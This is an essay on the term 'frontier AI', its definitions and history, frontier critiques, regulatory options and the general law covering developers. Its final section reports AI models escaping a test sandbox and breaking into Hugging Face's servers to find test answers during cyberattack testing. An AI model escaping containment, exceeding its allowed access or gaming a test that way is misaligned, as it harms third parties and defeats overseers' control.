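# Frontier AI: what the name implies, and whether frontier development should be governed by rules

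## What is frontier AI, and where did the name come from?

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Policy papers call the few companies that train such models frontier developers. In 2023, when the phrase entered politics, a UK government discussion paper gave as its main examples the language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. Stronger models have long since overtaken those, so they are no longer frontier models in the everyday sense. Some definitions also require that a model might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. This difference matters a good deal once a legislature writes a definition into law.

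### How companies make and release the models

Nearly all frontier models are foundation models, Stanford University's term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The standard example is the large language model. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word). After wrong predictions, the training software makes small corrections to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The resulting model can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions without separate training for each. A model that only composes music, by contrast, is a narrow model.

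Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this process. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are in effect single additions or multiplications. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that shaped much of the later debate, estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. Legislators like the measure because a developer plans its compute before training starts, and because more compute has generally meant a more capable model. But a regulator who knows the size of a run still has little idea which abilities the finished model will have. Average performance improves smoothly with compute, while particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Researchers dispute how abruptly, since part of the effect may come from the way they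 score the tests.

Developing a model means training and refining it. Deploying it means putting it to use, usually by offering it to others as a chatbot, through an API (an interface by which other companies' software sends requests to the model), or as an open release, in which the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Deployment can come long after development. The AI company DeepMind seems to have had its language model Gopher by December 2020, and announced it a year later. A thief can copy a model before the developer deploys it.

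A model's abilities can also change after deployment. Users found that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and developers have connected models to calculators and search engines. Some releases cannot be undone. When Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted them on several websites within a week, against Meta's terms. Many AI rules cover how a system is used in a particular setting, such as policing. A rule on development applies earlier, to the company that trains the model, whether or not it sells the model.

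### The history of the phrase

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the debate about regulating it. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, traced it in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it listed "frontier" as an adjective for work at the cutting edge of research or technology. Its first example, from the American periodical *Ordnance* in 1955, places guided missiles at the frontier of technology. Although missiles are dangerous, Nerlich reads the example as stressing innovation. The dictionary's other example is a 2018 tweet that lists artificial intelligence with blockchain and biometrics among "frontier technologies" that could help with health and economic development.

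She searched for the full phrase in Nexis, a news database, where the first uses date from 2018. In March of that year, *China Daily* reported a promise by Wan Gang, China's science minister, to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, *CIO Magazine* credited China with leading "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Scopus, an index of academic articles, returned only nine results, the earliest a 2019 article by Chinese authors on AI in medicine. That article called for a global governance framework, so interest in rules appeared early, but its concern was trustworthy health care. All of these writers used the phrase to mean advanced research, not a class of hazardous models.

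This was a quick search, and an earlier use may well turn up; Nerlich notes that the Chinese examples need more work. But it is enough to correct the claim that prompted it. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote in October 2023 that OpenAI had coined the term, which had appeared in print five years earlier. A definition based on danger was new in 2023, and OpenAI did have a part in that. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including four who listed OpenAI among their affiliations and others from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks.

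The white paper came out on 6 July 2023, and companies and governments took up the word "frontier" within weeks. On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body for frontier developers, with a joint statement on Google's blog titled *Frontier Model Forum*. The UK government had promised £100 million in April for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June it still described the taskforce's purpose as the "safe and reliable development of Foundation Models". On 7 September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, "given these potentially significant frontier risks", according to its first progress report (2023). On 19 September the responsible minister told Parliament, in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name reflected the team's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security.

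That day, the technology news site UKTN (2023) printed the definition that went with the new name. It matches word for word one in a July blog post by three of the white paper's authors. By 31 October, the government was using a different definition, which did not mention danger, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its guidance for the international summit at Bletchley Park.

| Definition | Date | Which models count | Deciding test |
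|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | Foundation models of high capability that "could possess dangerous capabilities", grave enough to put public safety at severe risk | Danger |
| Frontier Model Forum, as published by Google | July 2023 | Large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and perform a wide variety of tasks | Capability |
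| UK taskforce, as reported by UKTN | September 2023 | Highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could "severely threaten public safety and global security" | Danger |
| Summit guidance of the UK government | October 2023 | General-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | Capability |

The team did not keep "frontier" in its title for long either. In a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), announced that it was becoming the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. But the phrase "frontier AI" had stuck. Nerlich compares its two meanings, pioneering work and possible catastrophe, to the duck-rabbit drawing. Critics also associate it with the land grabs and gold rushes of American expansion, as in Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier"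 Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024).

### Danger or novelty

Suppose a company trains a model that beats every existing one at translation, tutoring, legal drafting and medical advice. Suppose also that thorough testing by the company and outsiders finds that it gives no useful help with weapons, cannot break into computer systems and does not evade its operators' control. This is plainly a frontier model by the Forum's definition, but not by that of Anderljung and colleagues, because it lacks the dangerous capabilities.

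A law using the Forum's definition would hold the company to every frontier duty, which would burden it and do little for safety. A law using the danger definition would exempt the company, which seems better, but nobody had the test results when training began, and some duties, such as a risk assessment before training, are useless afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" for this reason. They want to cover models that might turn out dangerous, and they advise regulators to assume that any next-generation, state-of-the-art model might. The imagined model therefore falls under both definitions on the first day of training. Once somebody has shown it to be safe, only the Forum's definition still covers it, so a law using the danger definition would have to settle who may show this and how good the evidence must be.

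A definition of frontier AI based on risk would be hard to apply with the available tests. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges that such a definition can exempt models that are highly capable but demonstrably low-risk. But it adds that risk is even harder to measure than capability, which developers generally cannot measure until they have trained the model.

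The capability test fails in the opposite case, when a model is dangerous but no longer new. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "frontier" to mean the most advanced models of the moment, and for that reason warns against governing only those. Models behind the frontier may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and more people will have access to them. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can still do so after a competitor releases something better, but under the Frontier Model Forum's wording it would no longer count as a frontier model. Read strictly, that wording might have excluded the model as soon as it was released, because it then became one of the "existing models" that a frontier model has to exceed. The British wording, "match or exceed", would keep the model in the category on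 its release, but not after a better one came out.

In its recommendations for the Bletchley summit, the Gradient Institute required frontier AI to be both cutting-edge and possibly dangerous. This definition would exclude a new model that testing had found harmless, as well as an older, dangerous model that a rival had overtaken.

Anderljung and colleagues disagreed about how to define frontier AI. Some preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at novel and broad capabilities, because a regulator could then recognise it without first judging how dangerous the product will be. One way to make this precise is to cover any model trained with more compute than those already deployed. An appendix discusses other options, including a fixed compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, which is simple, objective and knowable in advance. But as algorithms improve, increasingly capable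 models can be trained with less compute than the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a formula that would lower the threshold as models' benchmark results improve.

Another option in the paper is to regulate only models expected to exceed the most capable model that testers have already shown to be safe. This rule would update itself quickly, but a newer model can look smaller and still differ in a way that matters, such as through a better dataset or a more efficient algorithm. The paper finds none of these approaches fully satisfying. It insists on clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, to avoid burdening small and academic developers.

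The Institute for Law & AI paper adds a test of familiarity, borrowed from American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that manufacturers have made in the United States, and anyone who wants to make an unlisted substance needs permission. Under a similar rule, a model would count as frontier only until regulators understood it, however powerful it was. The imagined harmless model would be regulated at first and exempted later, which seems about right. A well-understood but dangerous model would need some other rule.

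Legislators have mostly defined frontier AI by compute, a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. This definition is imprecise, but better than none. Experts use the term in at least two senses. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the same institute, points out that courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the experts' meaning.

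### The range of possible rules

A definition of frontier AI determines only who must follow the rules. The rules themselves can range from no special duties to a ban. Under the lightest approach, no statute singles out frontier models, and developers are bound only by general law, such as negligence, computer-crime, consumer-protection and copyright law. Voluntary commitments add public promises, often in a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These promises are not legally enforceable in themselves.

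Disclosure rules make some of this compulsory. The company must report on its training runs, test results or accidents, but it still decides whether to release the model. Anderljung and colleagues put whistleblower protection under the same heading, because it is also meant to let regulators see what happens inside the company. Independent audit goes further, because outsiders check the company's claims. The head of the UK taskforce wrote in its first report that AI companies end up "marking their own homework" without a neutral third party.

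Under a system of approval, the company needs a licence. If the licence covers development, the company must get it before training a model, but if it covers only deployment, the company can train the model first. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for deployment and, more tentatively, for development, and these are the strictest enforcement options they consider. Under prohibition, the law would forbid training or releasing models beyond some limit, whatever the developer's own tests show.

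A legislature can combine most of these. It might require disclosure from every frontier developer and an audit only from the largest, while general law continues to apply to all of them. In debates about frontier AI, "unregulated" usually means that there is no frontier-specific law, meaning a statute that imposes duties on a company because it trains frontier models. The word causes much confusion because it literally means that no law applies, yet a company without such duties can still be sued or prosecuted like any other. People who want frontier development left unregulated normally want to rely on general law alone, perhaps with voluntary commitments, while those who complain that it is unregulated normally want disclosure, audits or licences as well.

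## Does the word "frontier" imply a place without law?

Critics of the name "frontier AI" say that it likens a commercial technology to open land, free to whoever gets there first. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier made this case in a February 2024 essay in *Jacobin*. In *The harms of terminology*, published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Helfrich (2024) urged readers to reject the term altogether.

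### The argument from American history

Sanders and Schneier start from *The Significance of the Frontier in American History*, a paper that the historian Frederick Jackson Turner read to the American Historical Association in 1893. The census had recently found that there was no longer a frontier line to report. Turner attributed the country's development to the free land in the West and settlers' advance into it. He thought frontier life made Americans practical, individualistic and democratic. On Sanders and Schneier's reading, Turner's frontier gave every white man a chance to win economic and political standing through hard pioneering.

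From the 1980s, historians in the New Western History movement, with Patricia Nelson Limerick among its leaders, challenged this account by writing about the differences of race, sex and class it had passed over. In Sanders and Schneier's summary, these historians held that talk of a frontier gave white settlers a polite excuse for taking what they wanted. Sanders and Schneier call such an excuse a "permission structure", a story that lets people do what they would otherwise recognise as wrong. Theodore Roosevelt used the frontier to justify expansion across the continent and then across the Pacific. The geographer David Harvey argues that capitalism needs new territory and, when it runs out, produces new kinds of space to expand into; on this view, AI is the latest such space.

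Sanders and Schneier argue that AI companies now take training data much as gold miners staked claims in 1840s California. The miners trespassed on public land, and the authorities still let them keep their claims and use the water. Much of the training data is under copyright, the companies' legal justification for taking it is untested, and the public is getting used to the practice. OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyans little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, some of which described murder and child abuse. Uber and Airbnb exploited loopholes in local taxi and hotel laws, or ignored them outright. Developers of self-driving cars tried to skip permits and staged fake demonstrations. Internet platforms were legally shielded from liability for what their users posted, and AI companies would like the same protection for what their models produce.

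They do not treat these comparisons as exact. They write that low pay for data labellers "surely can't be equated" with slavery, and that the race to build AI products is not the same as the gold rush. But both the race and the gold rush offer the prospect of profits large enough to distort people's judgement.

They accused Congress of leaving American AI "a largely unregulated frontier" by failing to legislate. They expected this to discourage other governments from regulating AI too, since Europe would hesitate to restrain its own companies while American ones went unregulated. (The European Union adopted its AI Act a few months later.) They also feared that a belief in American exceptionalism would turn AI into an arms race with China.

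The remedies they propose are mostly economic. They want decent conditions for data labellers, higher standards on bias and harmful output, and a "public option", meaning AI models under democratic control that any person or company could use. More ambitiously, they suggest capping corporate profits, raising the minimum wage or paying everyone a basic income out of the gains from automation. They also want governments to agree on a global minimum of regulation. Most of these measures would apply to AI companies whether or not they work on the most capable models, and none would require companies to stop calling their products frontier AI.

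The essay conflates four separate claims: that the word "frontier" evokes the history of western expansion, that the historical frontier was lawless, that AI development is lawless now, and that the word helps keep it lawless. Whether AI development is lawless depends on which laws apply to it, and at least the general law does. The other three claims are about history and language.

### What people hear in the word

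Turner contrasted the American frontier, which lay at the near edge of free land, with the European one, "a fortified boundary line running through dense populations". A frontier with sentries and customs posts is among the most closely policed places in any country. British ministers may not have had either kind in mind when they put the word in the name of a taskforce in 2023, and there is even less reason to suspect that China's science minister meant the American kind when he spoke of frontier AI in 2018.

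In science policy, "frontier" has long been a term of praise and an argument for government spending. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the Second World War, called his 1945 report to the president *Science, the Endless Frontier*. He argued that the federal government had always helped to open frontiers, for instance by providing land for pioneers, and should now do the same for science by paying for basic research. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also opens with this sense of the word, quoting the president on a new frontier of scientific discovery. It later uses "frontier" in the narrower sense when it recommends that federal agencies evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

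So an American audience can hear the history that Sanders and Schneier describe in the word "frontier", particularly when the speaker also talks of gold rushes and land grabs. It is much less clear that a British official or a Chinese researcher hears it. Even for Americans, the western frontier can suggest land grants and federal money as easily as the absence of law.

### Order and violence in the West

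Turner discussed the lawlessness of the frontier only in a footnote, because he considered it well known. He mentioned desperadoes there, and also vigilantes, whom he saw as "spontaneous organs of authority where legal authority was absent". Later scholars have taken more interest in these informal authorities, and some doubt that the West was lawless at all.

The economists Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill made the best-known case that the frontier was orderly in Mises Daily's *The Not So Wild, Wild West*, which first appeared in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies* in 1979. They used the West between 1830 and 1900 to test whether private groups can keep the peace without a state that monopolises force. Settlers in Iowa often occupied public land before the government had surveyed it or offered it for sale, which made them legally trespassers. They formed clubs to protect one another's claims.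 The club in Johnson County elected two marshals and seven judges, any five of whom could sit as a court, and its members pledged not to trade or associate with anyone who disregarded a settler's claim. Travellers in wagon trains wrote constitutions for the journey to California. When one company split and the two factions quarrelled over $75, they took the dispute to three arbitrators.

Some private enforcement was violent. Cattlemen's associations hired gunmen, and in the 1840s a feud between two armed bands in east Texas killed 18 people before Sam Houston, president of the Republic of Texas, called out the militia. Anderson and Hill report this as a failure. They also concede that government was always "lurking in the background", so no private arrangement was fully independent of it, and that they are describing peace only among white settlers. The Mises Institute, which republished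 the article, opposes what it calls statism, and the article was written to support a theory about life without government. Still, the club rules and arbitration awards it quotes are good evidence that squatters and emigrants made rules and often kept them.

Emigrants on the overland trail are a purer example, because police and courts were hundreds of miles away and travelers met people they would never see again. Reid's 1977 article *Knowing the Elephant* uses their diaries and letters to study how they treated property. In one company that was running out of food, a man offered another $5 for a biscuit and was refused. Some members had plenty of flour and most had barely enough, yet nobody seems to have thought that the hungry had a right to the surplus. Charles Gray, a New Yorker, kept four kinds of property separate on a single journey: his own, a share in a partnership's horse, the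 goods of his mess (the small group he lived with) and those of the whole company. When they reached California, he settled each account separately.

Reid concluded that the emigrants behaved like this because they had carried the law of the eastern states with them. If so, the trail is evidence of how people act for a few months after leaving a state, but not strong evidence of how they would act if they had never lived under one. Anderson and Hill partly concede this when they say the settlers may have arrived with shared ideas about who owned what.

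Newcomers to the Californian gold fields did abandon much of eastern law. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2012) compares an early mining claim to an armchair in a crowded café, which a customer keeps only while he is using it. A claim was typically ten to fifteen feet square, and many local codes allowed one per man. If a miner left his claim idle for more than a few days (three or five, under many of the codes), anyone without a claim could take it over. The miners said that these rules gave everyone an equal chance and stopped a few capitalists from monopolising the diggings. Sanders and Schneier use the gold miners as an example of people breaking rules to get rich at others' expense, but a comparable rule in AI, under which each company could hold one small claim and lost it by leaving it idle, would severely restrict the industry.

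McDowell's account fits gold rushes in other countries too. In Brazil in the 1980s, as in California, miners largely ignored the government's laws and settled disputes by their own rules, based on who came first and who was working the ground. Economists disagree about how well such rules worked. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) credits the Californian codes with controlling violence. Their earlier paper, *Order Without Law?*, showed that the codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of claim-holders, which led to constant insecurity and litigation.

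Respect for property doesn't rule out violence, and historians have long disputed how often people in the West shot each other. Pfeifer outlined the dispute in a book review for the *Annals of Iowa*. Robert Dykstra set out to debunk the West's violent reputation by counting homicides in the Kansas cattle towns. He found 45 in five towns between 1870 and 1885, an average of 1.5 per trading season. McGrath (1989), in *Violence and Lawlessness on the Western Frontier*, studied two mining towns, Aurora in Nevada and Bodie in California. Robbery, burglary and theft were rare there, and the killings nearly always resulted from gunfights between men who had chosen to fight.

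But these were small towns, and a town of a thousand adults with 1.5 killings a year has a homicide rate of 150 per 100,000. In most of the rest of the Western world at the time, a moderate rate was 10 or less. Roth, in *Homicide Rates in the American West*, calculates that an adult who lived in Dodge City from 1876 to 1885 ran at least a 1 in 61 risk of murder. Even in Oregon, which had the lowest rate historians have found in the West, the risk between 1850 and 1865 was at least 1 in 208. These are minimum figures, mostly from a single kind of record. Roth agrees with the debunkers that murder was not a monthly event in most western towns, so a good deal of the dispute is over whether to count killings or divide them by population. Dividing is the right way to measure how dangerous a place was.

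The arrival of courts did not end this. According to Ohio State University's *Homicide in the Trans-Mississippi West*, the historian Clare McKanna found extremely high homicide rates even in communities that were decades old. Courts cleared most white defendants, while black, Native American and Hispanic defendants were very likely to be convicted.

In most stories of peaceful self-government, the peace did not extend to everyone. McDowell found that American miners almost never fought each other over claims, but they used force to drive out miners of other ethnic groups. The government took most of what Native peoples lost in the West. Turner wrote that the settlers won each successive frontier by a series of Indian wars. Under the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the federal government moved eastern tribes beyond the Mississippi, and under the Dawes Act of 1887 it broke up tribal land into private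 plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. The Iowa claim clubs dated their rights from when the federal government had "extinguished" the Indian title.

Congress authorised much of the worst of western history, so it is wrong to blame it on lawlessness. That is a problem for anyone who uses "Wild West" to mean "unregulated" and offers legislation as the cure. It also suggests a better form of the critics' argument, which is that the law, when it does come, may favour the people who got there first.

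### Land first, law afterwards

The Californian gold fields provide an example. In 1873 a man in Placer County built a ditch to carry water to a mining settlement seventeen miles away. It crossed another man's mining claim and made the claim unworkable, so the miner repaired and reopened his own ditch, washing away part of the new one in the process. The ditch-builder's executor sued, arguing that an 1866 Act of Congress gave ditch owners an absolute right of way over public land. In *Jennison v. Kirk* (1878) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the miner. It held that the Act created no new right of way and only confirmed the rights people already had under the miners' own customs, which gave priority to the earlier claim.

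Justice Field explained this by recounting the history of the mines. The gold lay on federal land that was "not open by law to occupation and settlement". Miners occupied it anyway and drew up rules for each district, which California's courts and legislature accepted. From 1848 to 1866, these customs governed property in mines on the public land, and property worth many millions of dollars came to depend on them. Then Congress declared the mineral lands free and open to citizens and to people who had formally stated their intention to become citizens, and offered full title to many claim holders. The senator who wrote the Act told his colleagues that free mining had gone on all along with the government's "tacit consent".

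The state had also favored miners. A California statute of 1852 protected farmers and graziers already settled on public land against intruders, but it let miners enter the same land to look for precious metals. The state's highest court observed that this legalized what would otherwise have been trespass.

This is a stronger parallel for the critics than the gunslinger. The entrants took what they wanted without permission and built an industry on it, and by the time the legislature acted, a lot of money depended on letting them keep it. Sanders and Schneier come close to this point when they describe "public acquiescence to private use of resources". If legislators approved the copying of books and articles for AI training mainly because a large industry already relied on it, they would be doing what Congress did in 1866.

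There are differences, though, and not all of them favour the AI companies. In 1866 Congress gave away land that, under American law, belonged to the United States. Authors and publishers own much of the training data, and some have sued, so a statute approving its use would give away other people's property. If the Court had looked further back, it might have said something similar about the gold fields. Justice Field treated the United States as the owner of the land and did not mention the people who lived there before 1848.

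Law came late in the West because there were too many settlers, too far away, for governments to control, and this reason is also missing in the case of AI. Governments did try to control settlement. Turner wrote, "The East has always feared the result of an unregulated advance of the frontier". The British king forbade settlement beyond the Appalachian watershed in 1763, Washington wanted to settle the Northwest one state at a time, and Jefferson hoped to keep most of the Louisiana Purchase for the Indians. All of these efforts failed. McDowell says much the same of modern gold rushes, in which only armed guards around the clock will keep the crowds off the gold.

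Frontier AI has no such crowd of settlers. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can afford it, and a regulator could easily contact them all. If law comes late to frontier development, it will be because legislators chose to wait, not because there were too many developers to control. Open releases are the exception, because once a developer has published a model's parameters, thousands of people may hold copies, and the situation starts to resemble the crowded diggings.

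Turner thought the frontier bred "antipathy to control", and a particular dislike of tax collectors, but also greatly enlarged federal power. That power grew through the Louisiana Purchase, the public lands and the new western states, which Washington had created and which relied on it for roads and railways. Frontiersmen who disliked rules for themselves still welcomed a strong state that provided land.

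### The electronic frontier

People in technology had already borrowed the word for the internet. Sanders and Schneier quote John Perry Barlow, an early enthusiast: "Unlike previous frontiers, this one has no end." Barlow and his friends named their civil liberties organisation the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In February 1996 he published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty online and no means of enforcement that internet users had reason to fear. He was reacting to a US telecommunications law that President Clinton had just signed, part of which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet.

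The law professor Jack Goldsmith answered this view in a 1998 article, *Against Cyberanarchy*. He pointed out that internet users are always in some country, and that when a person in one country harms a person in another, courts can apply the rules they already use for cross-border disputes. A state can act against people, companies and property within its borders. It doesn't need to catch every offender, because a law that makes misconduct less worthwhile will reduce it.

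Goldsmith was right about power. Governments now routinely fine internet companies, block websites and prosecute users. Barlow did get some of the freedom he wanted, but it came from the law. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the 1996 statute's indecency provisions for violating the First Amendment. The same statute contained Section 230, the liability shield that Sanders and Schneier complain about. Without that intervention by Congress, courts would have kept applying ordinary defamation law to online platforms and working out how far it reached.

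A company in an industry that critics call unregulated may escape liability because no legislature has considered its business, or because a legislature considered it and granted an exemption. In the first case critics should ask for a new law, and in the second for the repeal of the exemption.

### Does the word affect the rules?

Calling AI a frontier could still make people less willing to regulate it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* says more generally that framings, metaphors and definitions can strongly affect policy agendas and how well laws work. This is plausible, but the experimental evidence on metaphor and policy is mixed.

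In the best-known experiments, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both. Readers of the beast version were more likely than readers of the virus version to recommend policing and punishment, and less likely to recommend social reform. In the first experiment, with several hundred participants, the gap was nearly twenty percentage points. When asked what had influenced them, most participants pointed to the statistics, and hardly any mentioned the metaphor.

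Gerard Steen and two colleagues then ran four experiments, published in 2014. They added a version of the report with no metaphor for crime, which the original study had lacked, and in two of the experiments they asked people for their views both before and after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky have since published further experiments that support the effect, so the question remains open, but an effect that appears under some study designs and not others is unlikely to be large.

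Crime reports are in any case very different from AI legislation. The participants read one paragraph and answered immediately, whereas a legislator sees the term "frontier AI" hundreds of times, usually next to a definition and often with a lobbyist present. Years of repetition might have an effect that one paragraph does not, or they might make the metaphor so familiar that nobody notices it. The direction of any effect is also unclear. Frontiers are dangerous as well as free, so a legislator who pictured one might decide to impose rules.

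The legislative record counts against the critics. The white paper that gave "frontier AI" its danger-based definition also argued for regulation, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses the word to identify the companies that owe special duties. The European Union, however, legislated under the name "general-purpose AI", and the British government used "frontier AI" for a summit that created no binding obligations. There are too few cases, and too many other differences between these governments, to measure the effect of a name. But the word has not stopped legislatures from imposing duties.

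Sanders and Schneier could reply that the duties would have been heavier under another name. Nobody can rule this out, but it is a much weaker claim than the title of their essay, which calls "frontier" the slogan of uncontrolled AI.

### The industry's agenda and present harms

Another objection to the term "frontier AI", unrelated to the American West, is that it directs attention to catastrophes that future models might cause and away from the people AI is already harming. Nerlich (2023) reports that Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda.

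Stilgoe had reason to see the industry's influence in the danger-based definition, since people affiliated with OpenAI helped write the white paper behind it. Others should therefore check what the definition leaves out, though the industry's involvement does not make it wrong. Developers know their models better than outsiders do, and it would be strange to ignore a company that warned of dangers in its own product.

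The Kenyan data labellers in Sanders and Schneier's essay would gain nothing from a law on catastrophic risk, however strict. Such a law also wouldn't help someone who lost a job opportunity because of a crude scoring program, since that kind of program is nowhere near the frontier. If "frontier AI" became another name for "AI that needs rules", these people would have a serious grievance.

Defenders of the term reply that it was never meant to cover all AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommends "frontier AI" for discussions of the most advanced models and other terms for other contexts. Legislatures have shown they can regulate more than one kind of AI. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for risky uses such as recruitment. California passed a law on companion chatbots within weeks of its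 frontier statute.

The reply works less well for a small public body that has to choose what to work on. The British taskforce's original remit, foundation models in general, could have included their fairness or their effect on jobs. By the time it had "frontier" in its name, the minister was describing its work only in terms of public safety and global security. Stilgoe's objection predicts this kind of narrowing. However, the taskforce said it was renamed because of the risks, which suggests that the worry about catastrophe came before the name.

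## Is frontier AI development outside the law today?

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the way it tests its models, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the centuries-old doctrine of public nuisance. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that new technology does not put the people behind it "above the law". General law does cover frontier developers, though no court has yet decided his claims against OpenAI.

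### The laws that bind everyone

A person harmed by an AI model can sue the developer for negligence. The claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and caused the harm as a result. Under product liability, it can be enough to show that the product was defective and caused an injury, but the parties may argue about whether software is a product.

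In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of the chatbots for months, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. OpenAI faces similar claims. Two advocacy groups filed seven suits over ChatGPT in a single day, some for wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In June 2026, Florida's attorney general filed a ten-count complaint against OpenAI that includes negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026).

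The European Union has made such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it.

The main American computer-crime statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors must usually prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and then obtained information or did damage. Victims who have lost enough money can also sue under the Act. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop it from sending its shopping agent to Amazon's website, and won a preliminary injunction, which a federal appeals court vacated in August 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026),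 the court reasoned that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon, the customer is the one who "accessed" the site.

Consumer-protection law does not usually require intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Only the FTC can enforce its statute, but every state has a similar law, and many of these let consumers sue too. In early 2025 the FTC finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to stop making the claim without evidence.

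The largest payment so far has come under copyright law. An author must prove ownership and copying, and the developer can reply that the copying was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Statutory damages for deliberate infringement can reach $150,000 a work, so a trial over the pirated copies might have ruined the company. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement covered only past conduct and set no precedent on training. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge on the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but warned that training on books without permission would often be illegal if authors could prove harm to their market.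 In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

Europe and the United States differ most on data protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer needs a legal ground for using personal data, even in training. Regulators can fine developers up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and individuals can sue for damages. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the country's regulator issued an order. Developers win some of these cases. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, because it provisionally accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that users could object. The United States has no general federal privacy statute. State laws partly fill the gap, but in most cases only the state can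 enforce them, and they tend to exempt publicly available information, which makes up much of the training data.

### The Section 230 argument

A developer might hope to escape some of these claims through Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. Under the statute, a platform is not treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

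The argument for extending Section 230's protection to AI is that a model recombines other people's text in response to a user's request, somewhat as a search engine does. This is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much weaker when it composes a new sentence, because that sentence comes from the developer's own system rather than from another person. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, and the two legislators who wrote Section 230 have also said it does not cover generative AI.

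The appeals courts appear not to have settled whether Section 230 protects developers from liability for their models' output, partly because developers have been slow to raise it as a defense. When a radio host sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statement that he had embezzled money, OpenAI won in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. The defendants in *Garcia* relied on freedom of speech. In any case, Section 230 concerns liability for publishing, so it would not protect a company whose model had broken into somebody's computer.

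### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI (2026), it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work, left off the filters it uses for public products, and kept the models in a test environment without direct internet access. The models escaped that environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they guessed it might have the answers to the test. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days.

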